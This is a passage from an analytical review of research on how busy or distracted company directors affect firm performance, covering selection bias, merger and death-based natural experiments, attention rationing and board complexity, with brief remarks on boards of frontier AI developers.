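Directors with many offers tend to choose good companies. An invented example shows how selection can hide the harm from extra seats. Suppose a strong director adds $10 million to a company's yearly profit when it is their only board, and an ordinary director adds $4 million. Each further seat reduces what a director adds at every one of their companies by $1 million, because they have less time for each. Strong directors get the most offers and end up with three seats each, while ordinary directors have one.

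Suppose a company gains $10 million from a strong director and $4 million from an ordinary one, but strong directors hold extra seats, which reduce the gain to each of their companies by $2 million. A company with a strong director then gains $8 million. A researcher who can count seats but cannot observe skill will find that companies with busy directors gain $4 million more, and may conclude that extra seats are harmless or even useful, because the $6 million difference in skill hides the $2 million loss.

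If strong directors were worth only $6 million, the same comparison would show no difference, because their extra $2 million of skill would cancel the $2 million cost of busyness. The 2003 study could therefore have found no difference even if busyness has a cost.

Even if holding more seats does make a director a worse monitor, that would not by itself justify a limit on seats. If the strong director in the first version could hold only one seat, they would add $10 million there, and the other two companies would have ordinary directors who add $4 million each. The three companies would gain $18 million in total, down from $24 million. Fich and Shivdasani stop short of recommending limits because a cap would weaken directors' incentive to monitor well in order to earn more seats.

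Selection can also make busy directors look worse than they are. A troubled company may recruit well-known directors to help it recover, and they will then be associated with its poor results. Fich and Shivdasani examined 2,314 appointments and found that a company's recent share returns did not predict whether it appointed a busy director. However, busy directors were more likely to leave after poor results. When a company's shares trailed its industry by 50%, the chance that a busy director left rose by 1.5 percentage points, compared with a normal departure rate of 6.7% for all outside directors. These departures should make the remaining busy boards look better than they are, so the true harm may be greater than the estimate.

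This argument is reasonable, but it covers only trouble that shows up in past returns. Directors who have seen a company's plans may know about problems long before investors do. Comparing a company with itself over time does not solve this problem, because it controls only for differences between companies that stay constant. A company whose growth is slowing, for example, may lose value and attract a different kind of director in the same few years.

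Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao found that a larger share of busy directors in one year was associated with a lower market-to-book ratio the next, but a low ratio was not associated with more busy directors later. This makes it somewhat less likely that a low ratio leads to more busy directors, though a third factor could still cause both.

The three-seat cutoff can also classify similar boards differently. In 1993 the hotel company Host Marriott and the newspaper publisher Gannett each had two busy outside directors, one of whom held eight or nine seats. Host Marriott's board counts as busy because it had four outside directors in total, and Gannett's does not because it had five. Adding an outside director with a single seat would have moved Host Marriott out of the busy group without giving its two busy directors any more time.

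Many boards must have been close to the threshold for being classed as busy. Fich and Shivdasani class 52% of outside directors as busy but only 21% of boards, which is possible only if, on average, not far short of half the outside directors on the other boards were busy. When they raised the threshold for counting retired directors as busy to six seats, the estimated reduction in market-to-book ratio hardly changed, at 0.040, but became less certain.

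The number of seats is also a poor measure of how much time a director's work takes, because it counts a seat at a custodian bank the same as one at a large universal bank. Better evidence would come from changes in workload that neither the director nor the company chose, and economists have looked for such changes in mergers, deaths and illnesses.

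## What happens when a director's workload suddenly changes?

Companies do slightly worse when one of their directors suddenly has less time for them, and slightly better when a director suddenly has more. Researchers have found this by studying mergers, deaths, illnesses and trouble at a director's own employer. These studies are better evidence than comparisons between busy boards and other boards, because differences in directors' skill cannot easily explain the results. But each study has weak points, and nearly all the evidence comes from listed companies in the United States.

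### How a natural experiment gets round selection

A natural experiment uses an event that changes a director's workload for reasons unrelated to the company under study. The strong director from the earlier example has three seats and adds $8 million to yearly profit at each company. Suppose another firm buys one of these companies and dismisses its board, and the director then adds $9 million at each of the other two. Neither the director's skill nor the companies' choice of director has changed, so the third seat had been costing each remaining company $1 million a year.

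Profits also move for other reasons, so researchers need a comparison group, such as companies in the same industry whose directors' workloads stayed the same. If profit rises by $3 million at companies where workloads changed and by $2 million at the comparison companies, researchers attribute the extra $1 million to the change in workload. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

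The method gives the wrong answer if the event affects the company other than through the director's time, and most doubts about these studies concern this problem. A merger, for example, removes the director's contacts at the acquired firm as well as the work. Trouble at one of a director's companies may be due to a recession that also hurts the others.

### Mergers that abolish a board seat

When one company buys another, most of the acquired company's directors lose their seats. Some of them also sit on the boards of companies that had no part in the deal. Hauser (2018), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, studied what happened at those companies. The sample comes from the S&P 1500, an index of about 1,500 US listed companies that leaves out the smallest. Nearly 85% of the companies in the index share at least one director with another company in it.

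When a director lost one S&P 1500 board seat, return on assets temporarily rose by about 0.3 percentage points at the companies where the director stayed, compared with others in the same industry at the same time. For the median company, that is nearly $6 million of operating income. The ratio of market value to book value also rose.

The directors also took on more work at their remaining boards, where they were about 4% more likely to join a committee and about 3% more likely to become a committee chair than directors who had not lost a seat. Profits rose most where the director's boards were far apart, which makes sense if the merger saved travel time as well as time spent on reading and meetings.

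A takeover could improve directors in other ways. They might learn from negotiating the deal, or work harder after seeing how easily a board can lose its seats. Hauser checked this by looking at bids that the buyer later withdrew, leaving the directors in their seats, and found no evidence that the merger itself explains the gains. The check is useful but imperfect, because these directors did not lose a position or sell their shares to the buyer, and either event might change how directors behave elsewhere.

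The result has held up in one close repeat. In *Busy directors and firm performance*, Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021) extended the sample and again found higher return on assets and Tobin's Q after a director lost a seat. The gains were larger when the acquired company was in a different industry from the company where the director stayed. Daniliuc and colleagues take this as further evidence that workload is the cause, presumably because following two industries takes more time than following one. But a seat in the same industry also gives a director more useful knowledge, so losing it may hurt the remaining company more.

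Daniliuc and colleagues studied Australian listed companies and found no significant change in performance across the whole sample after directors lost a seat on another board. Return on assets and Tobin's Q rose only at large companies. They suggest that smaller companies lose valuable connections when a director loses a seat, which offsets the benefit of the extra time.

### Separating lost work from lost connections

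In *Too busy or well-connected?* (*The Accounting Review*, 2019), Brown, Dai and Zur tested that explanation directly with American mergers. They sorted the acquired companies by how well connected their boards were. A director who loses a seat on an isolated board gains time and loses little else, while one who loses a seat on a well-connected board also loses access to people and information.

On average, performance improved at the companies where the directors stayed. It improved most when the board they lost had few connections, and stayed the same or got worse when that board was among the best connected. The average gain in Hauser's study therefore probably understates the value of the freed time, because some directors also lost useful connections.

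The two effects also fall on different parts of a director's job. Brown and colleagues measured monitoring by the quality of the company's financial reporting. According to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Zur works, they measured advising by research spending, the return on that spending, and investment residuals, which show how far a company's investment departs from what a model predicts. Both monitoring and advising improved on average after a director lost a seat. Losing connections reduced the gain in advising but made no significant difference to monitoring.

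If the result carries over to the oversight of frontier AI, a well-connected director with too little time may still give good advice on strategy but will monitor managers less well. Financial reporting is a narrow test of monitoring, though, because auditors and regulators also check the accounts, while a company's rules for releasing a risky product may have no outside check.

### Illness, awards and trouble at another company

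Mergers that free up directors' time are fairly rare. *How Valuable are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) instead examines events that take time away, and finds that such events distract about a fifth of independent directors in a typical year. The study covers S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013 and has 93,665 observations, each for one director at one company in one year.

Some of the events are personal, such as a serious illness or a major national or international award. Masulis and Zhang count an award as a distraction for two years, because winners tend to take on more commitments. They include *Time* magazine's list of 100 influential people among the awards, even though the 2009 list named the fraudster Bernie Madoff, because bad publicity also takes up time.

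The other events happen at another company where the director has an important role. They include falling profits or share returns, a large takeover or sale, a change of chief executive, an investigation into the accounts, and financial distress. Masulis and Zhang exclude directors who are commercial bankers, and cases where the two companies have a major customer or supplier relationship. A director counts as distracted if the events cover at least half of the company's financial year, or at least a quarter for illness.

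Illness and awards provide the cleanest evidence, because the companies' own fortunes do not cause them. But each distracted only about 0.4% of directors in a year, compared with 13.7% for falling share returns at another company and 13.1% for falling profits. Even a slight fall counts, since a company's result, relative to its industry's median, only has to be worse than the year before. This is probably true of about half of all companies in any year. Masulis and Zhang argue that a mild decline is less likely than a severe one to be the fault of a bad director who harms both companies. But a mild decline may not take up much of a director's time.

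Masulis and Zhang's evidence that these directors pay less attention is mixed. US companies must disclose when a director attends fewer than 75% of meetings, which happens in 2.4% of cases. In their introduction, they report that distraction raises that chance by 1.2 percentage points. That estimate compares each director with themselves in other years, but uses only the 17,055 observations that include data on directors' fees. The same comparison on 58,751 observations gives an increase of 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Other versions of the test on the larger sample, which do not compare directors with themselves, give 0.7 or 0.8 points.

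Distracted directors who trade in the company's shares also make fewer trades, which may mean that they know less about the company. Distracted directors as a group are quicker to leave when the company does badly. When the yearly share return is 69 percentage points lower (one standard deviation), the chance that a director leaves unexpectedly within two years rises by 1.4 percentage points for distracted directors and 0.5 for others.

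According to the introduction, the paper's main results are that one standard deviation more distraction lowers return on assets, a measure of profit, by 2.9% and the logarithm of Tobin's Q, a measure of firm value, by 3.76%. However, the body of the paper derives both figures from one director on a board of nine becoming distracted. A true one-standard-deviation change would be about 1.5 times as large. The figures are also not in percentage points. Median return on assets in this study is 15.7%, which is high because the measure is operating income before depreciation, so a 2.9% fall is a drop of about half a percentage point, to 15.2%.

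The 3.76% is a share of the logarithm of Tobin's Q, so it has no direct meaning for investors. The logarithm fell by 0.02, which means Tobin's Q itself fell by about 2%, from 1.69 to about 1.66.

The results hold when Masulis and Zhang use only events that do not reflect poor performance, such as takeovers and awards. Illness and awards on their own have effects of about the same size on profit and value, but the estimates are less statistically certain because there are so few cases.

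Distraction also seems to affect particular decisions. When the share of distracted independent directors rises by one standard deviation, the company's shares do about 0.5 percentage points worse in the three days around an acquisition announcement. The effect comes mainly from distraction among directors with acquisition experience. Accounting quality falls most when the distracted directors sit on the audit committee.

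The effect of distracted directors on accounting quality may be small. Masulis and Zhang measure accounting quality by the audit fees that a company's size, complexity and risk do not explain. By one of their conversions, if the share of distracted directors rises from none to a third, the chance that the company has to restate its accounts rises from 63.34% to 63.52%. The starting figure is high because it comes from a matched sample with many restatements. Another of their conversions implies an effect several times as large.

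The loss of value is greater at opaque companies, which tend to be younger, more volatile or harder for analysts to forecast. The paper's estimates imply that having a third of the independent directors distracted lowers Tobin's Q by about 5% at a fairly transparent company and 8% at a fairly opaque one. It is unclear whether the effect on return on assets also differs between the two.

Masulis and Zhang also tested affiliated directors, whom Fich and Shivdasani call gray, and found no significant effect on profit, company value or accounting quality when these directors were distracted. They reason that affiliated directors can advise but cannot credibly monitor, and conclude that the value of independent directors lies in monitoring.

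The test does not support so strong a conclusion. It uses only illness and awards, the rarest events in the study. Judging by the reported significance levels, the margin of error for a company whose only affiliated director is distracted is about plus or minus two percentage points of return on assets. The estimated effect of distracting one independent director is half a point, and the test would probably have missed an effect of that size for affiliated directors.

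### Executives whose own company is in trouble

Many independent directors are full-time executives at another company, and their main job probably comes first when it goes badly. Stein and Zhao (2019), in *Independent executive directors*, matched independent directors at US listed companies to their employers from 1996 to 2016. They counted an executive as distracted if the employer's share return was in the bottom fifth of the whole sample.

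Distracted executives were about 30% more likely to miss more than a quarter of board meetings, though the absolute change was small, from 1.56% to 2.04%. Good years at the employer made no difference to attendance, so the problem seems to be crises at work rather than the job itself. Still, executives at listed companies miss that many meetings more often than other independent directors, at 2.2% compared with 1.3%.

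Having one distracted executive on the board was associated with a return on assets 0.35 percentage points lower and a Tobin's Q 0.04 lower, which is 2.2% below the average Q. Stein and Zhao estimate the loss in value at $420 million for the average company, but a few very large companies raise that average. For the median company, with assets of $1.9 billion, the loss would be about $80 million.

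The study also gives more detail than the others on what boards do differently:

- Chief executives earned 2.0% more for each distracted executive on the board, or about $90,000 at the average level of pay. The increase was larger when the distracted director sat on the pay committee.
- A fall in company performance from the upper to the lower quartile raised the chance that the board forced out the chief executive by 95% when no director was distracted, and by 73% when one was.
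- Companies with distracted directors had more restatements caused by irregularities. A distracted director was on the board in 31% of these cases, compared with 19% of all observations.

The results on forced departures and restatements agree with what Fich and Shivdasani found about busy boards and dismissals, and the director's reputation is less likely to explain these results than theirs.

The main weakness of this evidence is that a director's employer and the company under study may have bad years for the same reasons, because companies often recruit directors from related industries. Stein and Zhao compare companies within the same industry and year, and also run a test that counts only how the employer did relative to its own industry that year. The harmful effects remain. They also match 3,046 companies whose directors had just become distracted with similar companies whose directors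 had not, and find a drop of 0.32 points in return on assets, almost the same as in the main test.

Companies may lose more when a director who is also an executive gets busier than they gain when that director has more time. Brown and colleagues found that companies gained less from a merger that ended a director's seat on another board when that director was also a chief executive or finance chief. They suggest these directors spend the freed time on their main job.

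### Deaths that leave more work for colleagues

When a director dies, the other members of their committees have more work until the company finds a replacement, and often for longer. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, studied how this affects the other companies where those members are directors. They identified 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which affected 2,551 of these other companies. The sample was drawn from the S&P 1500, according to Sanders (2015) in a digest, also titled *Distracted Directors*, for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals.

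When a director dies, surviving directors who sat on a committee with them inherit part of their work. Directors who sat on the same board but shared no committee with them have also lost a colleague, but they gain little work. Falato and colleagues therefore compare the share prices of the other companies that each group serves.

When the death was sudden, shares fell by an average of 1.55% at companies whose director had served on a committee with the person who died. Shares at the comparison companies rose by an insignificant 0.19%, a difference of 1.74 percentage points. The difference was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee, and when the directors or boards were already busy by other measures. The deaths of 189 chief executives had a similar but somewhat larger effect. In the following years, the affected companies had lower-quality earnings and paid their chief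 executives more generously.

The price falls look large for the amount of work involved. Going by the Spencer Stuart figures given earlier, an audit committee takes each member about 67 hours a year. If three survivors share a dead colleague's work, each takes on about 22 extra hours a year. For a company worth $2 billion, a fall of 1.74% is about $35 million. Investors would have to believe that 22 hours of one part-time director's year are worth that much, and notice the link between the two companies within days. The extra work could be much greater if the survivor has to take over as committee chair or help find a new chief executive. Chance could also have exaggerated the estimate. Only a third of the companies in the study had a director who shared a committee with the person who died. If the same is true for sudden deaths, the headline result comes from about 360 cases.

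Masulis and Zhang tested a similar chain of events in their own data and found only weak effects. They counted a director as distracted if a colleague on another board's pay or nomination committee fell ill or left and that board did not fill the place. This is a milder shock than a sudden death, and it leaves out the audit committee, where Falato and colleagues found the strongest effect, so both results can be right.

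### How large are the effects?

The table gives the effect at one company when one director's workload changes. The estimates are similar, except for those based on deaths.

| Study | What happens to the director | Return on assets | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser | Loses one board seat elsewhere | Up 0.3 points | Tobin's Q up about 2% |
| Masulis and Zhang | Distracted for most of the year, on a board of nine | Down 0.3 to 0.5 points | Tobin's Q down about 2% |
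| Stein and Zhao | Own employer's shares do badly | Down 0.3 to 0.4 points | Tobin's Q down 2% to 3% |
| Falato and colleagues | Committee colleague elsewhere dies suddenly | No comparable figure | Shares down 1.7% at once |

In a footnote comparing these studies, Stein and Zhao put the loss in Falato and colleagues' study at 4.6% to 7.3% over the year after the death.

The four studies agree partly because their data overlap. All four use large US listed companies, mostly in the same years, and some count the same events. Masulis and Zhang treat the directors of a takeover target as distracted from six months before the bid until the deal closes. Hauser measures how those directors' other companies perform after the takeover has ended their seat at the target. Part of the improvement Hauser finds could therefore be recovery from the distraction of the takeover. The withdrawn bids suggest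 otherwise, because the distraction ends there too, without a similar improvement.

*Director Attention and Firm Value*, by Renjie and Verwijmeren, studies directors distracted by shocks to unrelated industries in which they hold other board seats. It finds that these directors miss more meetings, the value of the companies they are neglecting falls, and those companies' managers tend to become inactive.

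A single distracted director seems to do more harm than a whole busy board. Fich and Shivdasani found that return on assets was 0.24 points lower at companies with a busy board, a smaller difference than most of the table's estimates for one distracted director. Selection could explain this, because it can hide the harm of busy boards when researchers compare companies. Or a sudden change may hurt more than a heavy load that everyone has planned for.

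The studies may also overstate the effect. A seat on a listed company's board takes roughly 275 hours a year, so a director who loses one gains about that much time. Even if the director gave all of it to one other company, a profit gain of $6 million would make each hour worth about $22,000. The average fee at S&P 500 companies is about $1,200 an hour. If directors' time were worth so much more than its price, companies would presumably pay for more of it, unless they do not know its value.

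The studies disagree about which boards are harmed most when directors are distracted. Falato and colleagues find that distraction does more harm when directors are already busy. But Masulis and Zhang find a weaker effect for directors with three or more seats than for those with fewer, perhaps because busy directors were already contributing less. Stein and Zhao find larger effects on small boards, where fewer colleagues can cover for a distracted director, while Masulis and Zhang find larger effects on boards of 11 or more.

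### What the designs cannot show

These studies measure changes of a fraction of a percentage point in profit, lasting a year or two, at companies that were mostly doing well. They cannot show what happens when directors are short of time for ten years. Companies and directors may adapt, for example by moving committee work to people with more time, which would make the lasting harm smaller. Small lapses in oversight could also build up unnoticed until something fails.

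Masulis and Zhang exclude banks and utilities from their samples. Their main tests of profit and value also exclude companies with a controlling shareholder or two classes of shares. Alphabet and Meta, which both develop frontier AI models, have two or more classes of shares. In 1,120 observations of companies with a controlling shareholder or two share classes, the results point the same way but are statistically weaker. Masulis and Zhang suggest that this may be because the sample is small, or because independent directors have less influence at these companies.

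Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026), in *Board Overload*, argue that overloaded directors fall back on rules of thumb and stop learning about unfamiliar subjects, and that their boards then neglect long-term strategy and systemic risk. If they are right, the most serious harm from directors' lack of time would hardly appear in a year's profits. Their article makes a legal argument and doesn't measure that harm. They mainly propose that regulators consider requiring boards to do fewer tasks.

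Researchers also disagree on whether the evidence supports limits on board seats. Falato and colleagues think limits may benefit shareholders, because boards whose directors have spare time can absorb shocks better. Hauser warns against this conclusion. In the merger study, board membership stays the same and only the director's other commitments change, while a limit would also change who sits on the board. The study therefore doesn't measure the skill, experience and contacts that companies would lose.

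Extra work at one company does not always reduce a director's effort at another. In Ljungqvist and Raff's model, it can reduce or increase that effort. When they studied shocks that made directors busier on one board, they found that monitoring at the directors' other boards could also rise or fall. Masulis and Zhang's results weaken when they include trouble at a director's less prestigious companies, which suggests that directors do not cut their time equally everywhere.

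## Which of their boards do busy directors neglect?

Busy directors mostly neglect the boards that do least for their reputation, which tend to be those of their smaller companies. When one of their companies gets into serious trouble, they also take time away from the others. Attendance records show both patterns, though the measured differences are small. Counting a director's seats misses these patterns because it assumes each board gets an equal share of the director's time.

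### Why a director would not split the hours evenly

Attention rationing means deciding which boards get less time when a director lacks time for all of them. The usual theory comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who in 1991 modelled a worker with several tasks and limited effort. The worker puts each hour where it brings the greatest personal return. If the return on one task rises, that task gets more hours and the others get fewer, even if the other tasks haven't changed. Masulis and Zhang base their study of distracted directors on this reasoning. The theory also explains why strong rewards can backfire. For example, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gives them a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

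For a director, much of the return is reputation, and more people notice what happens at a large company.

A hypothetical director has 600 hours a year to divide among three boards. Company A is a household name, B is mid-sized and C is small. In this example, the director's reputation gains w × ln(h) from each board, where h is the hours spent there and w is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. One more hour on a board adds about w/h, so each hour adds a little less than the one before. The director does best when w/h is the same on all three boards, since otherwise moving an hour from one to another would raise the total. That gives A 300 hours, B 200 and C 100.

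If A receives a hostile takeover bid that doubles the value of an hour there, its w rises to 6 and the best split becomes 400, 133 and 67 hours. B and C each lose a third of their hours, although nothing has happened at either company. If a crisis doubles C's w to 2, A and B lose less, about 14% of their hours each.

The exact numbers depend on the formula, but the direction is the same whenever each extra hour brings a smaller gain than the last and the total number of hours is fixed. A director who could find another 300 hours could give A 600 without taking any from B and C. A retired director might manage this, but a sitting chief executive probably could not.

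### Attendance, committee work and departures

In *Independent director incentives*, Masulis and Mobbs (2013) tested whether directors neglect their less prestigious boards. They used 86,330 yearly observations of independent directors at S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2006, about half of them from directors with more than one seat in the index. They measured prestige by stock-market value and compared the companies each director served. A board ranks high if its company is worth at least 10% more than the director's smallest, and low if it is worth at least 10% less than the director's largest. The middle board of three can therefore rank both high and low.

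The ranking is specific to each director, so the same company can rank first for one and last for another. One director in the sample, Vernon Loucks, held at least three seats throughout. He attended at least 75% of meetings every year at his largest company, the brewer Anheuser-Busch, but fell below that in two years at the much smaller Affymetrix.

| Measure | More prestigious board | Less prestigious board |
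|---|---|---|
| Missed over a quarter of meetings, largest against smallest company | 2.13% | 3.08% |
| Same, high-ranked against low-ranked boards, after adjustments | 1.64% | 2.47% |
| Gone from the board a year later, largest against smallest company | 10.8% | 13.3% |

The adjustments account for company size, among other things, so better attendance at large companies does not fully explain the gap. Once Masulis and Mobbs took the ranking into account, the number of seats a director held did not clearly predict absence. Fees seem to matter less than prestige, since they found no significant link with attendance when they ranked each director's boards by fees instead of company value.

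The difference in attendance is about one percentage point, and 97% of directors meet the attendance threshold even at their smallest company. But only gross neglect puts a director below the threshold. A director could miss two of a board's eight meetings in a year, or attend all of them without reading the papers, and still meet it.

The pattern is weaker for committee work. Directors had an 83% chance of sitting on the audit or pay committee, and the chance was 1.6 percentage points higher on their high-ranked boards. They were less likely to sit on both committees on their low-ranked boards. Boards have a say in who joins a committee, so committee membership only partly reflects what directors want.

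Smaller companies seem more likely to lose their busy directors when things go wrong. When a low-ranked company's yearly share return went from a 35% gain to a 12% loss, the chance that the director was gone a year later rose from 10.5% to 13.1%. The same fall made no difference at high-ranked companies. The measure counts any seat the director no longer holds, so it may include some that ended in a takeover.

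### Is prestige really the cause?

Small companies may differ from large ones in ways that these adjustments miss. Masulis and Mobbs therefore looked at boards that moved up a director's ranking because another of the director's companies had lost market value, and where the company that moved up had not grown by more than 10%. They compared 319 such cases with 1,713 seats held by other independent directors on the same boards. Over the next two years, the directors whose ranking had changed became less likely, relative to their colleagues, to miss over a quarter of meetings.

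This is better evidence, but it depends on few absences. In a stricter sample of 81 seats at companies that had not grown, the improvement was larger. But these directors had been absent more often than their colleagues beforehand, so some of the improvement may only be a return to normal. Their committee service did not rise significantly more than their colleagues'.

The study's figures on company performance are harder to accept. On a board of nine, one more independent director who ranked the company high was associated with a return on assets 2.1 percentage points higher and a Tobin's Q about 10% higher. That is seven times the gain in return on assets that Hauser found when a director lost a whole seat elsewhere. The ranking also creates part of the link with Tobin's Q, because companies that investors value highly tend both to have a high Tobin's Q and to come near the top of their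 directors' lists. Masulis and Mobbs report a similar result for profit when they rank companies by sales, which avoids this problem, but they mention no such result for Tobin's Q.

Their results on dismissals fit the theory better. They identified 380 cases in which a company forced out its chief executive. When share performance fell from the top quarter of companies to the bottom quarter, the chance of a forced departure rose by 126% at companies with an average proportion of directors who ranked the company high among their boards, and by 97% at companies with no such directors. A companion paper, *Independent Director Reputation Incentives* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2013), reports that companies take fewer actions that hurt shareholders when more of their independent directors rank them high.

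This may help explain why studies of busy boards find such small average effects. Of the companies that most of their independent directors ranked high, 43% had a busy board, compared with 34% of those that most ranked low. A study that only counts seats combines both groups, so good monitoring at the high-ranked companies could hide neglect at the low-ranked ones.

### When a regulator steps in at one company

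Factors other than prestige also affect how directors divide their time. In *Neglecting Peter to Fix Paul*, Pugachev and Schertler (2020) studied directors who sit on the boards of both a bank and a non-financial company, using 1,245 enforcement actions that US regulators issued against banks between 1990 and 2017. An enforcement action typically orders a bank to fix a problem, such as too little capital or poor control of lending. The bank's directors have to see that it complies, and they can face personal penalties if it does not.

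The share prices of the non-financial companies fell around the time of the enforcement action, and fell further when the action was more severe. This may be because the more valued directors went to fewer meetings at the non-financial company and more at the bank during enforcement.

Pugachev and Schertler tested three other possible explanations. The company may borrow from the bank, and a bank in trouble may lend less. Investors may think less of a director whose bank is in trouble with its regulator, and lower their valuation of the director's other companies. Or weak companies and weak banks may pick the same kind of director, so both would have run into trouble anyway.

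They conclude that none of these can fully explain the results, so each may still explain some of the fall in share prices. Pugachev went further in *Essays in Banking*, a dissertation with an earlier version of the study, and judged the alternatives unlikely. The change in attendance is the best argument against the lending explanation, because a company that was losing its credit would need more of the director's time, but these companies got less.

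The fall in share prices reflects what investors expected, which may differ from what the companies later lost. The attendance result is close to a direct observation of directors rationing their attention, because it compares the same person's attendance at two boards over the same period.

### What a company can expect from a shared director

A prominent company may benefit from having busy directors, because they are experienced and give it more than an even share of their hours. Most of the harm falls on their less prominent companies. A leading AI developer is probably a high priority for many directors, so its board may get more attention than the number of seats they hold would suggest.

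How a director ranks a board depends on their other commitments, though. A director who runs another company will probably put that job first when it goes badly, as Stein and Zhao found. Directors who care about their reputation may also favor work that outsiders can see. They get credit for removing a failing chief executive or rescuing a takeover, but few people would notice if they read a safety test closely and asked for it to be run again. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning applies to tasks within one board as well as between boards, so even a favored company could get too little of this less visible work.

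A high rank among a director's boards also does not protect a company when something goes wrong at another. In the example, if an hour at B becomes worth twice as much, A loses a quarter of its hours, from 300 to 225. A's board could count the director's other seats before the appointment, but it could not have known which of those companies would have a crisis, and it may not find out when the crisis comes. Bank examiners' findings are confidential in the United States, so a director may not be free to explain why they have less time. Colleagues would notice missed meetings, but they are less likely to notice that a director now reads only the summary of the board papers.

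A director's companies can also have crises at the same time, especially if they are in the same industry. If an hour becomes worth twice as much at all three companies in the example, the best split is still 300, 200 and 100 hours. Company A therefore doesn't get the extra 100 hours it would have got in a crisis of its own. If a serious accident involving one developer's AI model led governments to investigate the whole industry, a director of another developer who also sat on the board of a chip maker or a cloud computing company might have urgent work at both.

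There is little research on crises that hit several of a director's companies at once, because economists have mostly tried to keep them out of their studies. Renjie and Verwijmeren used shocks to unrelated industries, and Masulis and Zhang checked that their results held when they left out recessions. But Masulis and Zhang did find that distraction does more harm when several events compete for a director's attention at once. A shared crisis might have one advantage, because what a director learns from a problem at one company may save time at the next. Ljungqvist and Raff's model allows for this effect.

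## How much more work does a complex company demand?

Directors of complex companies spend more time on the job. In the euro-area bank figures given earlier, directors of the most important universal banks declared nearly four times as many days as directors of custodians and asset managers. Outside banking, researchers studying complexity have mostly looked at board size, each director's committee work, profits and company value rather than hours.

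### What researchers count as complexity

Researchers cannot directly observe how hard a company is to oversee, so they use features that should make oversight harder. The most common are size and the number of business lines or countries, since a director of a conglomerate has to follow several markets at once. Others are debt, which brings lenders with their own demands, and research spending, which pays for projects that outsiders find hard to judge. Some studies instead measure opacity, the gap between what a company's managers know about it and what an outsider can learn.

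These features don't always go together. A large supermarket chain is fairly easy to follow, while a small drug developer with one product may be almost impossible for a director without medical training to assess.

Loughran and McDonald (*Measuring Firm Complexity*, 2024) instead measure complexity from the words in companies' annual reports. They began with 374 words and used a statistical method to drop those that added little to predictions of audit fees and two other outcomes that complexity should affect. The final list has 53 words, including "lawsuit", "derivatives" and "securitized". A company's score is the proportion of these words in its annual report.

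### Do complex companies gain from larger boards?

Economists long favored small boards, partly because early studies found that companies with fewer directors were worth more. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) found in *Boards* that this holds only for simple companies. As boards grew, Tobin's Q, a measure of company value, fell at simple companies but rose at complex ones, which need more advice. Across the whole sample, Q was therefore highest at companies with very small or very large boards. The number of outside directors drove the relationship between board size and Q. An early version of the study, which FinanceProfessor Blog (2004) summarized, used 2,740 yearly observations from 1992 to 1998 and looked at diversified, indebted and research-heavy companies.

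Research-heavy companies fit the pattern less well. Coles and colleagues found some evidence that these companies have a larger share of managers on their boards, and that their Q rises with that share. They suggest that managers' detailed knowledge of the company matters more at these companies.

Loughran, McDonald and Yang repeated the test with the word list on more than 75,000 yearly observations from 1995 to 2022 (*Board Size and Firm Complexity*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Companies with more complexity words had larger boards, again because they had more outside directors. Boards were larger at companies whose reports used many accounting, hedging, international or organizational terms, but smaller at those whose reports used many financial or legal terms. The researchers think that lawsuits and complicated financial instruments call for confidentiality and close monitoring, which suit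 a small group.

In this study too, larger boards went with a lower Q on average, but the link was weaker or absent at companies with accounting, hedging or organizational complexity. Loughran and colleagues conclude that larger boards raise the value of companies that need broad advice. Their summary supports only the weaker claim that the link between board size and value is more favorable at these companies than at others, which could just mean that a large board does them less harm.

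Both studies also have the selection problem described earlier, because a successful company may expand abroad and then add directors who know the new markets.

Adding directors gives a board more hours, but each new director has to learn the business first. Suppose every director gives 275 hours a year. If a simple company takes 100 hours to follow, each director has 175 left for questioning managers and giving advice. If a complex company takes 200 hours to follow, each director has only 75 left, so the company would need two or three extra directors to gain as much time for that work as a simple company gains from one.

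### Companies that outsiders struggle to understand

Independent directors can even harm a company if learning about it is too hard for them. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tested this using rules that forced some American companies to change their boards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules required audit committees to consist only of independent directors, and the exchanges later required boards to have independent majorities. Many companies already complied, so the study could compare how performance changed between 2000 and 2005 at companies that had to add independent directors and at those that did not.

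The researchers used the work of stock analysts, who also study companies from outside, to estimate how hard it is to get information about a company. They assumed that a company is harder to understand if few analysts follow it, if the analysts' profit forecasts differ widely, or if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

On average, adding independent directors made no clear difference. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, reports what happened when the share of independent directors rose by ten percentage points, or about one seat on a board of ten. At the quarter of companies that were easiest to understand, return on assets was 1.3 points higher, Tobin's Q 8.1% higher and the yearly share return 3.8 points higher. At the quarter that were hardest to understand, return on assets was 1.7 points lower, Q 15.8% lower and the share return 2.4 points lower. (Tung gives all these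 figures as percentages, but those for return on assets and share returns are almost certainly percentage points.)

These effects are very large for one seat. A 1.7-point fall in return on assets is nearly six times the gain Hauser found when a director lost a board seat elsewhere. The method is also valid only if companies that did not meet the new rules in 2000 differed from the others afterwards solely because their boards changed. But companies without an independent audit committee may also have had weaker accounts and paid more to comply with the rest of the 2002 law.

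Tung doubts that analysts' difficulties are a good measure of directors', because directors can see internal papers and analysts cannot. Companies also influence the accuracy of analysts' forecasts by choosing how much to tell them. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

The study did not measure hours, but lack of time is much of what makes it hard for a part-time director to get information. Masulis and Zhang describe distraction as making it temporarily harder for a director to learn about the company, which leaves the director more dependent on what managers provide. This may be why they found that distraction does more damage at opaque companies.

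Coles and colleagues found that complex companies gain from outside directors, while Duchin and colleagues found that opaque companies lose from them. These findings can both hold because a company with many business lines can still be easy for outsiders to understand. Both studies suggest that managers are useful on the boards of research-heavy companies, where much of the important knowledge is technical and internal. But managers can oversee themselves only weakly, so these companies also need independent directors with enough time to learn what the managers know.

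### More committee work, less advice

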